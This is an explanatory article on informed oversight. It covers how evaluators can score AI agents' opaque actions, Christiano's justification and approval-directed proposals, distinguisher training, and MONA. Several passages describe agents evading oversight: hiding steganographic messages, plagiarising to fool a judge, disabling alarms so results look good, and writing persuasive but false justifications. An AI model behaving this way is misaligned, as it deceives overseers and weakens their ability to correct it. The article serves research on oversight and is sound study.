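# Requiring explanations from AI agents so that evaluators can score actions they do not understand

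## Why an evaluator may be unable to score an action

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It might edit code, run commands on a server, answer messages or set up experiments. Developers shape an agent's behaviour largely through an evaluator, which scores what the agent does. The evaluator may be a human, another AI model or a human with AI assistance. Reinforcement learning then makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, evaluators also score proposed actions to decide which should go ahead.

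An evaluator may be unable to tell whether an action is good because the action is opaque, meaning that the evaluator cannot work out unaided what it is for. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), suggested in his early writing that the agent should justify each action by stating, in terms a person would use, what the action is for and why it should work. The agent would learn to imitate human actions together with the reasons people give for them, and the evaluator could safely give a low score to an action that serves no purpose a person would admit to. How much a justification helps depends on why the evaluator cannot understand the action.

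The problem has recently become practical. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to a press account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is far more work than a reviewer can retrace in half an hour.

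### The score and the value

An agent faces a situation x and produces an action y. The evaluator gives the action a score, B(x, y). The action also has a true value to the principal, U(x, y), which nobody observes directly. For an agent that drafts email, x is the inbox and the request, y is the draft, B is the mark a reviewer gives the draft, and U is how well the reply would serve the person who sends it. Training makes actions with a high B more likely, so it works only to the extent that B is a usable proxy for U.

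B can be quite inaccurate and still do this job. Split it into the true value and the evaluator's error e:

B(x, y) = U(x, y) + e(x, y)

A well-trained agent produces the action with the highest expected score, E[U(x, y)] + E[e(x, y)], where E is the expectation given the agent's information. If that information doesn't help predict the error, the second term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value. For example, random errors in a tired reviewer's marks slow training down but don't push it in a wrong direction. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a 2016 statement of the problem on a former reference site for AI alignment, requires B to be an "efficient" estimate of U relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent can't predict whether the score will be too high or too low.

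The condition fails when relevant information that the evaluator lacks affects what the agent produces. The expected error then differs between actions, and training favours the actions that the evaluator overrates. If a habit earns high scores because the evaluator lacks the information to see its flaws, training strengthens that habit, even if the agent never planned to mislead anyone.

### Informed oversight

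An evaluator may be unable to score an action even when it is more intelligent than the agent that chose it. In the 2016 statement of the informed oversight problem, a strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A (B stands for both the evaluator and its score). B wants to give rewards that encourage A to do its best according to U, but A may have thoughts while choosing y that B never has. The evaluator therefore has to be informed as well as intelligent, and the informed oversight problem is the problem of getting it informed.

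In one example, A solves a Sudoku that has a great many solutions (a newspaper Sudoku has only one) and writes down part of the solution it found. U is high if the squares A has filled in belong to some full solution, which A knows they do. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of B's solutions disagree with A's squares. B cannot conclude from this that A is wrong, since A may have had a different solution in mind. In another example, A produces pictures of cats, and U is high if a picture carries no steganographic message, meaning one hidden in variations of the image too slight to notice. B cannot detect such messages, so it has to give the same score to a clean picture and one with a hidden message, and training does not favour the clean one.

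Cryptography gives cleaner examples of both. A one-way function O, such as the standard hash function SHA-256, is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose U is high for strings y that equal O(111s) for some string s, where 111s is s with three ones in front. An agent that starts with s and computes y knows that y qualifies, but an evaluator that sees only y cannot check this. Suppose instead that U is high for strings that do not equal O(111s) for any short s. The agent is supposed to output a random string, but the evaluator cannot distinguish a random string from O(111s) for a randomly chosen s.

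A comment on Arbital's statement divides these examples into two groups, according to whether the agent can prove that its action is good. In the Sudoku example and the first hash example, the agent can provide the full grid or the string s, which the evaluator can check quickly and easily reward the agent for providing. In the cat pictures example and the second hash example, a short proof exists only when the action is bad, and the agent that produced the bad action would lose by supplying it. According to the comment, real cases mostly have arguments on both sides, and the hard part is to get the agent to give the negative ones. One idea is to reward the agent for informative explanations, but this also changes which actions it picks.

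The 2016 statement describes two other remedies, both with drawbacks. B could examine A's thought process as well as y, which would in principle give B access to all of A's information. But B would then have to understand how A's mind is built, and a method that assumes little about A's internals would be better. In the second hash example, B could require A to generate its string by a provably random procedure. This works for random strings but does not appear to extend to very different problems.

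### Consequences, purpose and origin

"The evaluator does not understand the action" can mean at least three things, and an explanation that cures one may leave another untouched.

The evaluator may fail to foresee an action's consequences. For example, a principal who cares about human health might want an agent to advance basic science that improves cancer treatment decades later. The evaluator can understand the purpose of this research but can't be sure it will succeed. Developers can carry out an action and look at its early results before scoring it, but they can't wait decades to score it during training. The score therefore has to include the evaluator's own prediction of long-term effects, so the evaluator's skill at predicting limits what the agent can learn.

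An evaluator may also understand what an action does but not see its purpose. For example, an agent that defends a company's computers against intruders might remove a rarely used account's permission to write to a certain folder. An engineer who reads the command knows what it does and can confirm that the permission is gone, but she cannot tell whether the change closes a route into the system, prepares one, or serves no purpose. Giving her everything the agent observed, including the logs and network traffic, will not settle the question if the agent has drawn a conclusion from the logs that she has not.

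Finally, the value of an action may depend on how the agent produced it, which the evaluator may not know. Christiano gives the example of an agent trained to make original art and scored by a judge with excellent taste. The agent has seen far more pictures in training than the judge ever will. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that it can either paint something new of fair quality, worth 6 to the principal, or copy a little-known masterpiece, worth 0 because the principal wanted new work. The judge does not recognise the copy and gives it a 9, but gives the new painting a 6. Training therefore teaches the agent to plagiarise, and would do so more reliably if the judge had better taste.

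The evaluator understands the copied picture's purpose and may be able to foresee that people will hang it and admire it, but doesn't know how it was made. Two identical images can differ in value because one is new work and the other is a copy, so a score based on the image alone will be wrong about at least one of them. Unless the evaluator comes across the original, they need evidence about the process. If the agent looks up pictures in an external memory, the evaluator can check which ones it consulted. But if the agent's network has memorised the masterpiece in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, there is no record of a lookup to inspect. Christiano thought this case would require new techniques, and left open whether a general solution exists or whether delegation has an inherent limit here.

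### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's interest in evaluators came from an agent design he described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Most thinking about AI safety had dealt with goal-directed agents, which choose actions by how well they expect them to advance a goal. His alternative has a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Approval here is a score for how good an action looks to the evaluator in advance, and outcomes affect it only through Hugh's expectations.

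A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, including moves that its owner would have called blunders. Arthur, the agent in Christiano's proposal, instead plays the moves that Hugh, its human overseer, would call good after long thought. Christiano accepts that Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits its quality. He argues that the arrangement is still worthwhile because the ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say, and in one version Hugh enters an actual rating only now and then, which Arthur uses to update its predictions. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in an instant, with assistants and powerful computers to help him. He can also rate each choice about which line of play to explore instead of the final move, and many small, well-judged choices may add up to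 play far better than his own.

Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge, gives it a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, then crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses and accepts the risk of collapse to save a few minutes. Christiano offers two corrections, and would probably use both. Hugh can give the top rating to the action that was best given what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing scores well only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or he can base the ratings on how good or bad each outcome is. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for a detour (again invented numbers), crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but now loses to the detour. With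 either correction, Hugh rates better if he understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering, which again calls for informed oversight.

Christiano argues that the design is safe because it should fail gracefully. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error, but an approval-directed agent whose overseer is apathetic and rates everything superficially will merely act without much energy or care, and somebody will soon notice. This argument is less persuasive when the overseer is not careless about everything but careful with a blind spot, like the judge of the plagiarised pictures, because the faulty actions then look excellent and nobody has a reason to check them again. Christiano recognised that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh overrates because he does not understand them. He proposed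 making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, so that Hugh would disapprove of any step that searched for such actions. That helps only if Hugh can understand the internal steps, and Christiano was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

### Justifications, chains of thought and reports

The word "explanation" covers several kinds of text, and evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the others.

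A justification is an argument for the action. Here, the argument is that anyone who steals this account's password could alter the company's backups, and that removing the permission would close that route without disrupting any current program, because none needs it. The evaluator can check whether the account had access to the backups and whether any program needs it. The argument can be sound even if the agent chose the action in some other way and put the argument together afterwards.

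A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. For the same change, it might run to several pages of log entries, guesses, dead ends and arithmetic, most of it useless as an argument. It can still be useful to an evaluator because it may be part of the process that produced the action, and so may include something the agent would leave out of a justification.

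A report on how the work was done makes claims about the past, for instance that the agent searched ninety days of logs and tried the change on a copy of the system first. An evaluator checks such claims against records. The judge of the pictures needed this kind of report. A justification of why the composition works and what mood the colours create would not have helped, because it would fit the copied picture just as well as the original.

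A chain of thought is also a less complete record than it looks, because a model can do part of its work without writing anything down. The usual measure of how much work a model can do this way is its *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the measure to Astra without a chain of thought and estimates a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the top of the test suite. Even at the low end, Astra could do reasoning that would take a human several minutes without any of it appearing in the text an evaluator reads.

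## Scoring an action together with a human-style justification

Christiano set out his proposal in Arbital's *Imitation and justification*, using the board game Go as the example. A program can learn Go by predicting the next move in human games, then play by sampling from its predictions. In Christiano's version, humans also give a reason for each move, and the program learns to produce the move and the reason together. In a real game, it still produces both, then discards the reason and plays the move. The same procedure could apply to any task in which people can explain their actions.

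The reasons are the kind a teacher gives when discussing a Go position. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. A player might say that a group of stones is dead, meaning that its owner cannot save it from capture, or that a stone is a ladder breaker. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones in a zigzag across the board. A ladder breaker is a friendly stone in their path that lets them escape, so a sensible opponent doesn't start the chase when one is in place.

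Christiano expected reasons to speed up learning because they contain information that moves don't show. A program could study many games in which nobody plays out a ladder, and it would have to work out what a ladder breaker is without seeing a chase. One sentence of commentary could explain the idea directly. Human students depend on their teachers' commentary in the same way. Reasons also make mistakes easier to correct. If the agent plays badly because it mistakes a living group for a dead one, its written reason may include that error, and a person who reads it would know what to fix. Christiano allowed that people might have to adjust their reasons so that the agent could learn them.

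### Training against a distinguisher

Reasons are also useful when an agent is trained to pass for human. A distinguisher judges whether a human or the agent produced a piece of behaviour, and the agent scores higher the more human its behaviour looks.

The training data can come from ordinary use. The agent usually just acts, but on a small, random fraction of decisions it writes down an action and a reason without carrying out the action. A human then supplies their own action and reason, the distinguisher tries to tell the human's answer from the agent's, and training adjusts the agent to make this as hard as possible. If an agent makes 50,000 decisions a day and the fraction is one in a thousand, people have to supply 50 examples a day. These examples come from situations the agent meets in use, including ones nobody foresaw before it was deployed.

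Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the mathematics of this contest for two neural networks. One network generates samples, such as images, and the other estimates the probability that a given sample is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. For the agent, let p_human(y) be how often humans produce action y in a given situation, and p_agent(y) how often the agent does. If the distinguisher sees equal numbers of human and agent examples, its best possible score is the probability that a human produced y:

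D(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_agent(y))

The formula follows from the distinguisher's training reward, which is log D when the example is human and log(1 − D) when it is the agent's. For a given action, the average reward is therefore proportional to p_human log D + p_agent log(1 − D), which is highest at the value of D above. If humans play a move 30% of the time and the agent plays it 10% of the time, D is 0.75, and the agent can raise its average score by playing that move more often. If humans never play a move, D is 0.

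When the agent produces every action exactly as often as humans do, D is ½ everywhere and the distinguisher does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a perfect copy is the unique optimum for the generating network, and that training reaches it if both networks are flexible enough and the distinguisher is optimal at every step. Real networks have no such guarantee. For example, they found that if the generating network trains for too long without an update to the distinguisher, it can start to produce the same few samples repeatedly. An agent with this fault might reuse a few standard actions and justifications.

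With reasons added, the distinguisher scores a pair, the action y and its justification j. *Adversarially Learned Inference* (2016) derives the same formula for pairs, which in the present case becomes:

D(y, j) = p_human(y, j) / (p_human(y, j) + p_agent(y, j))

The agent can now score ½ everywhere only if its moves and reasons go together as they do for humans. Suppose it plays human-like moves and writes human-like reasons, but explains a move in the empty centre with a remark about saving a corner group. The move and the remark each look human, but the pair scores close to 0.

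### Why reasons make low scores safe

The formula describes an ideal distinguisher that has the exact frequency with which humans and the agent produce each action. A real distinguisher relies on the features it can detect, and for some actions it can detect only that they are opaque. Christiano's central claim is about these actions. A human expert's moves often look pointless to a weaker player, so a distinguisher that gave low scores to every action it could not interpret would give low scores to many human actions, and training would discourage this.

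Suppose 20% of human actions and 30% of the agent's are opaque, and the distinguisher sees equal numbers of human and agent actions. An opaque action is then the agent's with probability 0.30 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.60, so the best score for it is 0.40, not much below the ½ that a perfect imitation would get. If some of the agent's opaque actions serve no purpose, they get the same score as the expert's deepest ideas.

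Now suppose that every action comes with a reason, and that the distinguisher can check the reason even when it could not have thought of it. Reasons check out for 95% of the human's opaque actions but only a third of the agent's. For every 1,000 actions from each, the figures are:

| What the distinguisher sees | Human actions | Agent actions | Probability that the action is the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
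| Opaque action, no reasons available | 200 | 300 | 0.60 |
| Opaque action, reason checks out | 190 | 100 | 0.34 |
| Opaque action, reason fails | 10 | 200 | 0.95 |

The score for an opaque action whose reason fails drops from 0.40 to 0.05. The distinguisher can score these actions this low because only 10 of the 1,000 human actions are in that row. The score for an opaque action with a sound reason rises to 0.66, so the expert's deep moves no longer score lower because they are grouped with opaque actions whose reasons fail.

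The result in this example depends mostly on the experts being able to give a checkable reason for 95% of their opaque actions. If they could do so for only half, 100 human actions would fail the check, compared with 200 of the agent's, and an action that failed would be the agent's with probability 0.67, barely higher than the probability based on opacity alone. The method is therefore suited to work that experts can explain, and is much less useful for work in which they act on hunches.

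The distinguisher's advantage also depends on the agent's reasons being worse than the humans'. Suppose training improves the agent's reasons until 95% of them check out, the same rate as the humans', while the agent still takes 300 opaque actions to the humans' 200. Then 15 of the agent's actions and 10 of the humans' fail the check, so the probability that a failing action came from the agent is back to 0.60. The probability is also 0.60 for actions that pass, since 285 are the agent's and 190 are the humans'. This is harmless if the agent has replaced its purposeless actions with purposeful ones that are hard to follow. If it has kept the old actions and learned to write better reasons for them, the distinguisher has lost its advantage. The figures are the same in both cases. Whether a stated reason is the one that produced the action is a separate problem.

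### Likeness to humans and value to the principal

A distinguisher's score measures how human an action looks, not how good it is. A typical human mistake, given with the mistaken reason people typically offer for it, gets ½ if the agent makes it as often as people do. A brilliant move that no human would play gets 0, and a correct explanation does not help if no human would have given it. In the terms of the previous section, the evaluator's score B differs from the true value U wherever people are wrong or could do better.

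Complex actions score low when they fail to serve what Christiano calls "the kinds of goals the human would claim to pursue", but people do not claim every goal they have. An engineer might remove a colleague's access to a folder out of rivalry and write that she is tightening security. If her action and her stated reason go into the training data, an agent that reproduces both imitates her perfectly. The distinguisher can reliably detect only actions that no respectable purpose would explain.

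Christiano compared imitation with his approval-directed design, which risks perverse instantiation, where the agent finds an action that meets the letter of the objective in a way nobody wanted. Suppose that one odd action fools the overseer into a rating of 9 out of 10, and that a human would take it once in a thousand times. An agent that maximises approval takes it at every opportunity. Against an ideal distinguisher, an agent that took it half the time would get a score of 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5), or about 0.002, because a human would take it far less often. This protection holds only for actions the distinguisher can recognise, and the reasons are meant to widen that range.

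Christiano compared imitation with approval-direction and judged that imitation has most of the same advantages, with minimal risk of perverse instantiation. He suspected that perverse instantiation would not be a serious problem for practical approval-directed systems either, but wanted to keep it in mind. He also sketched a version in which a second player criticises the first player's reasons and both try to pass for human.

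Christiano's main concern about imitation was that copying a person may be harder than doing the task. A person might stack blocks quickly and topple the tower 1% of the time, while a clumsier agent topples it every time at that speed but would succeed if it worked slowly. The person never works slowly, so a slow success gets a score of 0. A fast failure resembles the person's occasional accident, and an agent that always fails this way gets 0.01 / (0.01 + 1), or about 0.01. Training would therefore push the agent toward fast failure. The person could slow down to set an example, but would then need to know what the agent can do, which may be harder than stacking blocks. His list of open problems on Arbital includes a simple remedy, in which the human operator also tries to fool the distinguisher by doing the task in a way that could pass for the agent's.

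### Reasons collected from players

Later researchers have built several parts of this procedure, often for other purposes. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a program to give human-sounding reasons for moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, then matched each transcribed remark to the action it belonged to. This produced 225 pairs of actions and reasons.

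The researchers turned the remarks into rules that generate a suitable sentence from a move and the positions before and after it. This gave them correct answers to test against. They then trained a neural network, of the kind used for translation, to turn positions and moves into sentences. On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network's sentence matched the correct rule 69% to 80% of the time, while a program that always used the most common rule matched 17% to 20%. The network had evidently learned when a remark fits the situation, but more from the researchers' rules than from the players themselves.

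In a second experiment, 53 people watched videos of three robots fetching food in a redrawn version of the game. One robot gave reasons, another only announced its moves ("I will move right") and the third displayed numbers. Viewers found the robot that gave reasons the most satisfying, and one wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". They found the robot that displayed numbers the least satisfying.

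These ratings provide little evidence about scoring. The three robots behaved identically, so viewers had no better or worse actions to tell apart, with or without reasons. Ehsan and colleagues also stated that the reasons need not reflect how the agent really decides. They planned to test something close to what an evaluator would want to know, by adding errors to the reasons and seeing how inaccurate these could become before viewers lost confidence.

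*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) expands the data to more than 2,000 samples from 60 players. Its raters watched a single action with three reasons: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers unanimously chose as the best. They judged, among other things, whether each reason looked human and whether it adequately justified the action. This is closer to Christiano's proposal, but the actions came from human players, so no rater had to recognize that a machine's move was pointless when the reason given for it was plausible. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, says the first stage was meant as an existence proof that a program could generate satisfactory reasons.

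### Thoughts that steer the action

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) tested Christiano's claim about learning speed more directly. Hu and Clune trained agents in BabyAI, a simulated maze of rooms where an agent carries out written missions such as fetching a key or putting one object next to another. The agent can see only a few squares ahead, and doors and walls block its view. Ordinary imitation learning copies the demonstrator's actions. Hu and Clune's agent also learned to write the demonstrator's thought at every step, such as "open red door to explore", and then to choose its action based on that thought. The training objective added the errors in thoughts and actions, with thought errors counting double.

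This agent learned much faster than one that copied only actions, and was still ahead at the end of training. Its lead grew as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. To rule out network size as the explanation, Hu and Clune trained an almost identical network without the thoughts, and it did substantially worse. When they supplied correct thoughts from outside, the agent performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions, so its remaining failures came mostly from poor plans.

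The result supports Christiano's expectation under favourable conditions. The thoughts came from a hand-written program that solved a million mazes. The researchers translated the program's internal states into English, with a little random noise added. Each thought therefore correctly explained why the program acted as it did, which can't be expected of people describing their work as they do it.

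The thoughts were also useful for supervision. Except when moving about, the agent nearly always announced an action before taking it. Hu and Clune therefore stopped the agent whenever a thought mentioned something they had declared unsafe, such as touching a red object or picking up a ball, which prevented almost all unsafe behaviour. This worked even when the mission was to pick up the forbidden object. The method relied on the thought coming first and steering the action, whereas Christiano's agent may write its action and reason in either order and then discards the reason. It was also much easier than judging an opaque action, because the thought named the next step and the evaluator only had to compare it with a list. Hu and Clune warned that agents trained on human thoughts could pick up human flaws, including "false yet persuasive rationalizations".

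In one case, the agent's thoughts also made debugging easier, as Christiano had predicted. An early version of the agent did well in training but failed in tests, and its thoughts showed it switching back and forth between wrong plans. In training it had only acted on perfect thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. The researchers fixed this by gradually replacing the perfect thoughts with the agent's own.

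### Critics that tell expert answers from model answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the distinguisher to language models by training a single model both to answer questions and to act as a critic. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic then sees the question with that answer and an expert's, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, and the answering model earns one when the critic picks its answer instead. Ties earn an adjustable partial reward.

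The researchers first tried a critic that judged one answer at a time. As the model approached the expert's level, this critic began guessing, and its verdicts became useless for training. In the theory, this is the point where D equals ½ everywhere. On university-style mathematics problems with the smallest model, replacing the comparison with single verdicts reduced accuracy from 41.3% to 36.9%. Removing the critic's reasoning before its verdict reduced accuracy to 35.9%.

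Cai and colleagues tested the method on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the mathematics problems, and poetry. For poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5B: correct | Mathematics, 7B: correct | Poetry, 7B: beats the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
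| Copying expert answers with added reasons | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Training against the critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Training with an automatic answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not available |

Training against the critic beat copying the expert's answers on every task, and on Countdown it came close to training with an automatic checker. The expert answers on Countdown are correct, so an answer that passes for the expert's is likely to be correct too. In poetry, the model trained against the critic still lost to the expert three times out of four.

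The row with added reasons suggests that training on reasons does not always speed up learning. The untrained model invented a reason for each expert answer, and was then trained to copy both the reason and the answer. This helped the larger model in mathematics but failed badly on Countdown, probably because the small model could not write good reasons. Copying reasons seems to help only when their writer understands the task. The critic never sees the model's reasoning, so it can catch a bad answer but not a bad justification.

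*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) applies a similar comparison to agents that act over many steps in simulated households, online shops and science experiments. At each step of an expert's record, the model sees the expert's action and an alternative from an earlier version of itself, in random order. It writes out its reasoning and earns a reward only if it picks the expert's action, so in effect it practises being the distinguisher. Across two models and the three environments, this improved results by an average of 5.85 points over plain imitation, and control runs showed that extra data or longer training did not account for the gain. Comparing good actions with plausible mistakes evidently teaches the model something that imitation does not. However, the reasoning is not scored separately, so a model that picks the right action for a bad reason earns the full reward.

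*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic that does score the reasoning. They found that the obvious training method, labelling all expert reasoning good and all model reasoning bad, tends to teach the critic the difference in style. If the critic can recognise the model by its phrasing 99% of the time, the model gets a low score whether or not its reasons are sound, and training mostly improves its phrasing. The same could happen to Christiano's distinguisher, which would then never need to check the reasons.

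To address this, the researchers included both styles in the good and the bad examples. The good examples included the model's own reasoning whenever it reached the expert's answer, and the bad examples included expert reasoning with errors inserted. The critic therefore can no longer tell good from bad just by recognizing who wrote the text. The final answer is also only a rough guide to the quality of the reasoning, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

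Training against this critic beat copying the expert's reasoning in seven of nine combinations of model and test, using the best of three settings for each. On school arithmetic, one model scored 70.1% with copying and 85.8% when the critic learned from a single verdict at the end of each piece of reasoning, but only 38.4% when the critic learned to judge every word or word fragment. The more detailed critic was less reliable to train on, and in some runs the model's score kept rising while its answers got no better. It was better at locating mistakes, however. When Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operation in otherwise correct reasoning, the critic's score fell most sharply within one word fragment of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

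## Giving low scores to actions that cannot be explained, and what it costs

A distinguisher gives an action a low score when people would be unlikely to take it and give the same explanation. Under a simpler rule, which leaves out the comparison with people, the evaluator gives an action a low score unless they can see why it is good. The engineer who cannot tell why an agent removed an account's permission would then give the change a low score, without having to decide whether it was a mistake, an attack or a clever defence. Training on these scores moves the agent towards changes she can follow. The score only has to be lower than those of the agent's other options. If the unexplained change gets 3 out of 10 and a routine one gets 6, the agent learns to make the routine one.

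### Wei Dai's suggestions and Christiano's replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, proposed this rule to Christiano in an online discussion about an agent that defends a computer system. The rule would limit the agent to the evaluator's level of ability, but Dai thought that was acceptable because Christiano had a plan for raising that level, called amplification. The evaluator would use copies of the current agent as assistants, and so become more capable as the agent did. Dai suggested that if the rule failed, the agent could produce an explanation with each action for the evaluator to use as a hint.

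Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that human intelligence may depend heavily on such actions. For example, smiths were hardening steel by quenching it centuries before anyone could explain what happened inside the metal. An evaluator who insists on understanding every action would never allow these. Amplification might not help in time, because by the time the assisted evaluator understands one such action, the agent will also be more capable and will have found others that are harder to understand.

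Christiano had two objections to using explanations as hints. First, the evaluator sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and the agent proposing the action has little reason to give one. A second agent could supply it, as in debate, though he considered it an open question whether debate works. Second, an agent may know things from complicated patterns in its training data that no hint can convey. For example, an agent trained on records of a million intrusions might have learned that a certain mixture of log entries tends to precede a theft. That knowledge could be spread across its weights, leaving it with no argument to give the engineer.

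Dai answered that the evaluator might not need to state a reason. If an action worked in practice, the evaluator could see that, and the explanation could just point to the results. He guessed that the agent's real advantage was a kind of memory, because it had learned from every past example in training, while the evaluator judged each new action with fixed knowledge. Perhaps the evaluator could also have access to the training data.

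Christiano thought that accepting an action because it worked brought back the original problem, since the agent might know that a result was bad even though it looked good. Suppose the principal wants protection from attack and gives a high score whenever there seems to have been no attack. Training then favours whatever makes the principal believe there was no attack, and disabling the alarms may be easier than stopping the intruders. Access to the training data gave Christiano some hope that oversight was possible, but it did not guarantee that the evaluator would learn as much from the data as the agent had.

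He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" was a clear instruction. Every action has many consequences that the evaluator understands and many that they don't. For example, restarting a server affects the timing of every program that depends on it. An evaluator who had to foresee every consequence would reject every action, but one who only had to foresee some of them may miss an important one.

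Dai then proposed that the evaluator ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. The evaluator would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences they hadn't foreseen, but Dai suggested that this would also happen if they made the decisions themselves. Christiano said it would not, because people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work. Imagining having had the agent's idea doesn't give the evaluator the reasoning behind it. He allowed exceptions for people who find a good action by luck or by running a very powerful search. He considered such searches dangerous for the same reason as the agent, because a search through enough actions for one that looks good may find one that only looks good.

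Dai also asked whether the problem would remain if the agent learned by imitation instead of reinforcement. Christiano thought imitation would remove the incentive to find actions that merely look good, but evaluators would still need to know what the agent knows in case it developed harmful aims of its own. He also did not see how an imitator could compete with agents trained by reinforcement learning, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing.

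By this point Dai had identified a misunderstanding. He had assumed that evaluators would give high scores only to actions whose good consequences they could foresee, as in Christiano's approval-directed design. Christiano explained that under this rule, if a model trained on past data could predict that an action would turn out well but the evaluator could not, the agent would have no incentive to use its knowledge. Scoring by results would restore the incentive but make the agent unsafe. An evaluator might instead reason that similar actions have worked before. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning too important to give up, but conceded that it carries the same risks even when nobody scores by results.

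Dai pointed out that people run these risks without any AI. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try several defences and keep one that stops the alarms, even if it only blinds the detector. The example weakens Christiano's contrast between the evaluator's own ideas and the agent's, since people don't always know why their decisions work. The risk is still much greater with AI, because training can try millions of defences rather than a handful and is far more likely to find one that blinds the detector.

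### The particle accelerator

Christiano gave an example of this drawback in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

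The AI in this example gives a justification, but the evaluator can't check it, so the rule has to treat it as missing. Approving the design is more reasonable if the results are easy to judge. Physicists can measure whether the beam reaches the intended energy, but a successful measurement would not rule out a dangerous feature elsewhere in the design.

How much a principal loses by refusing opaque designs also depends on what competitors do. In the same interview, Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If people could opt out of the race and keep what they owned, they could go slowly and understand each step. But faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of resources, so a principal who refuses every opaque design may fall behind one who accepts them. Christiano guessed that without competition the problem might still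 be a third as large, because most people would want progress soon anyway.

An evaluator should refuse an unexplained action when accepting it has a negative expected value. Let p be the chance that the action is good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. The expected value of accepting is pG − (1 − p)L, which is negative when p is below L / (G + L). If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the evaluator should refuse when the chance of a good action is below 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, that threshold rises to 99%. But p is hard to estimate for actions the evaluator doesn't understand. A good past record is weak evidence if the agent's training rewarded good-looking results, because that training also produces more actions that only look good.

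### MONA: the rule as a training method

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned a version of the rule into a way of training agents in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They focused on hacking that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might switch off an alarm and then do what the alarm would have caught.

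Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the later rewards it leads to. In a situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, and E is again the expectation. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If switching off an alarm leads to a high reward ten steps later, some of that reward is credited to switching off the alarm and reinforces that action, whether or not anyone sees the connection.

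MONA removes the later rewards and puts the evaluator's judgement in their place:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is the evaluator's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic, meaning that it covers only one step, but the evaluator looks ahead when giving approval. The agent can therefore still learn long plans if the evaluator sees the value of each step. For example, an evaluator who sees no use in switching off an alarm gives that action little approval, even without knowing that it is the start of a hack. A reward ten steps later no longer makes up for the low approval, because the agent is optimised for one step at a time.

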